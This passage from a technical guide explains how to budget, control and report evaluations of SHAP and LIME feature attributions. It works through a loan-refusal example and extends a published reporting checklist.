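The best way to allocate 21.6 million evaluations depends on the claim. If the lender wants to explain only Alice's refusal, and the model has twelve features, they can evaluate all 4,096 coalitions with about 5,270 background rows. They could instead explain five applicants, using 2,500 rows and 1,500 coalitions for each.

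A study of average scores should spread its budget over more people. Let true scores differ between people with a standard deviation $\tau$, and let one run have an error of $\varepsilon$. The average over $N$ people with $r$ runs each has the variance

$$\frac{\tau^2+\varepsilon^2/r}{N}.$$

For $\tau=0.15$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, 120 people with three runs each give a standard error of 0.014, and 360 people with one run each give 0.008. But with only one run per person, we can't estimate the seed-noise floor. Running the explainer three times for 30 people and once for another 270 also takes 360 explanations, but lets us estimate the floor with a standard error of about 0.009 for the main result.

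This advantage depends on the errors being independent between people. If everyone shares the same 40 background rows, adding people doesn't average out the error from those rows. Adding people also doesn't remove the error from scores that use absolute values. A feature with a true attribution of zero and a random error of 0.05 has an average absolute attribution of 0.04, however many people the study includes. For these scores, each explanation needs to reach a minimum accuracy.

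The analyst can also use the pilot to estimate the spread of the score differences, then enter it in the power formulas to calculate the number of evaluation cases needed. Pilot cases used to choose settings should stay out of the final evaluation, because those settings may suit them unusually well.

### Controls

An explanation's score needs to be compared with one that should be low and one that should be high. Random feature rankings should score low, and a short fixed list of obviously important features is a harder baseline to beat. Planted rules or inputs with a known answer provide cases where a good explanation should score high. If it scores no better than a random one in these cases, the evaluator has to fix the score before using it. Evaluators can catch other common problems by counting the features whose removal has no effect and by recomputing the score with another plausible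 replacement value.

Sarpong and Commey also recommend checking whether explanations change when the model does. The analyst either replaces the trained parameters with random ones or retrains the model on shuffled labels, then explains the same cases again. An explanation that stays the same can't be describing what the model learned. LIME with a very narrow kernel would fail this check, for example, because its coefficients are nearly zero for either model. An explanation that does change passes the check but may still describe the model inaccurately.

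When two methods disagree, they suggest looking for simple causes first:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and the same features.
2. Compare their backgrounds and their rules for absent features.
3. Measure each method's sampling error against a run with a larger budget.
4. Report a real disagreement only if none of these accounts for the difference.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey's checklist of July 2026 has ten items for studies that use additive attributions. They offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. It covers the explanation itself well but says less about the evaluation, so the list below extends it:

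| Item | What to state | In their checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Model and output | training data, class, probability or log-odds | yes |
| Features | encoding, binning, grouping, signed or absolute values | yes |
| Background | population, number of rows, how the software drew them | yes |
| Absent features or neighbourhood | filling rule; LIME's sampling, distance and kernel width | yes |
| Budget and seeds | coalitions or copies, reruns, what each seed controls | mostly |
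| Software | package, version and changed defaults | no |
| Score settings | replacement values, number of features removed, output scale, handling of ties | partly |
| Cases | independent unit, number of cases, how the analyst chose them | no |
| Intervals | method, resampled unit, correction for multiple tests | partly |
| Exclusions | dropped cases and failed runs, with reasons | no |
| Controls | results of each control, including failures | partly |

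One of their worked examples shows why the budget entry needs care. A credit-risk model is explained with TreeSHAP, an algorithm that computes exact Shapley values for tree-based models. The background is 1,000 reference samples from the training data, and the approximation entry reads "exact computation; no sampling error". That is true only relative to those 1,000 rows, not to the larger training set they were sampled from.

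### If the full procedure costs too much

Sampling can take a lot of computation, much of it spent trying to establish an exact order of features. Suppose an applicant's five largest attributions are 0.21, 0.20, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.04, each with a standard error of 0.02. The gap of 0.14 between the third and fourth is five times its standard error, so the lender can already report the top three as a group. To confirm the order within that group at the 10% level, where the gaps are only 0.01, the lender would need about 22 times as many samples. The extra samples would add little useful information, because the three features matter almost equally.

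Exact methods can also remove part of the computation. TreeSHAP works for random forests and boosted trees, linear models have a simple formula, and KernelSHAP can evaluate every coalition if there are only about ten features. The lender then only has to choose the background, and can often use many more rows.

If neither option is available, the lender has to make a weaker claim. Alice's five runs, for example, disagreed too much to justify naming three principal reasons for her refusal. The lender could report only that the ranking is unresolved, or it could use more computation on her case. The German Credit training set has only about 790 rows, so using all of them would take eight times as much computation as using 100 and would leave only the error from sampling coalitions.
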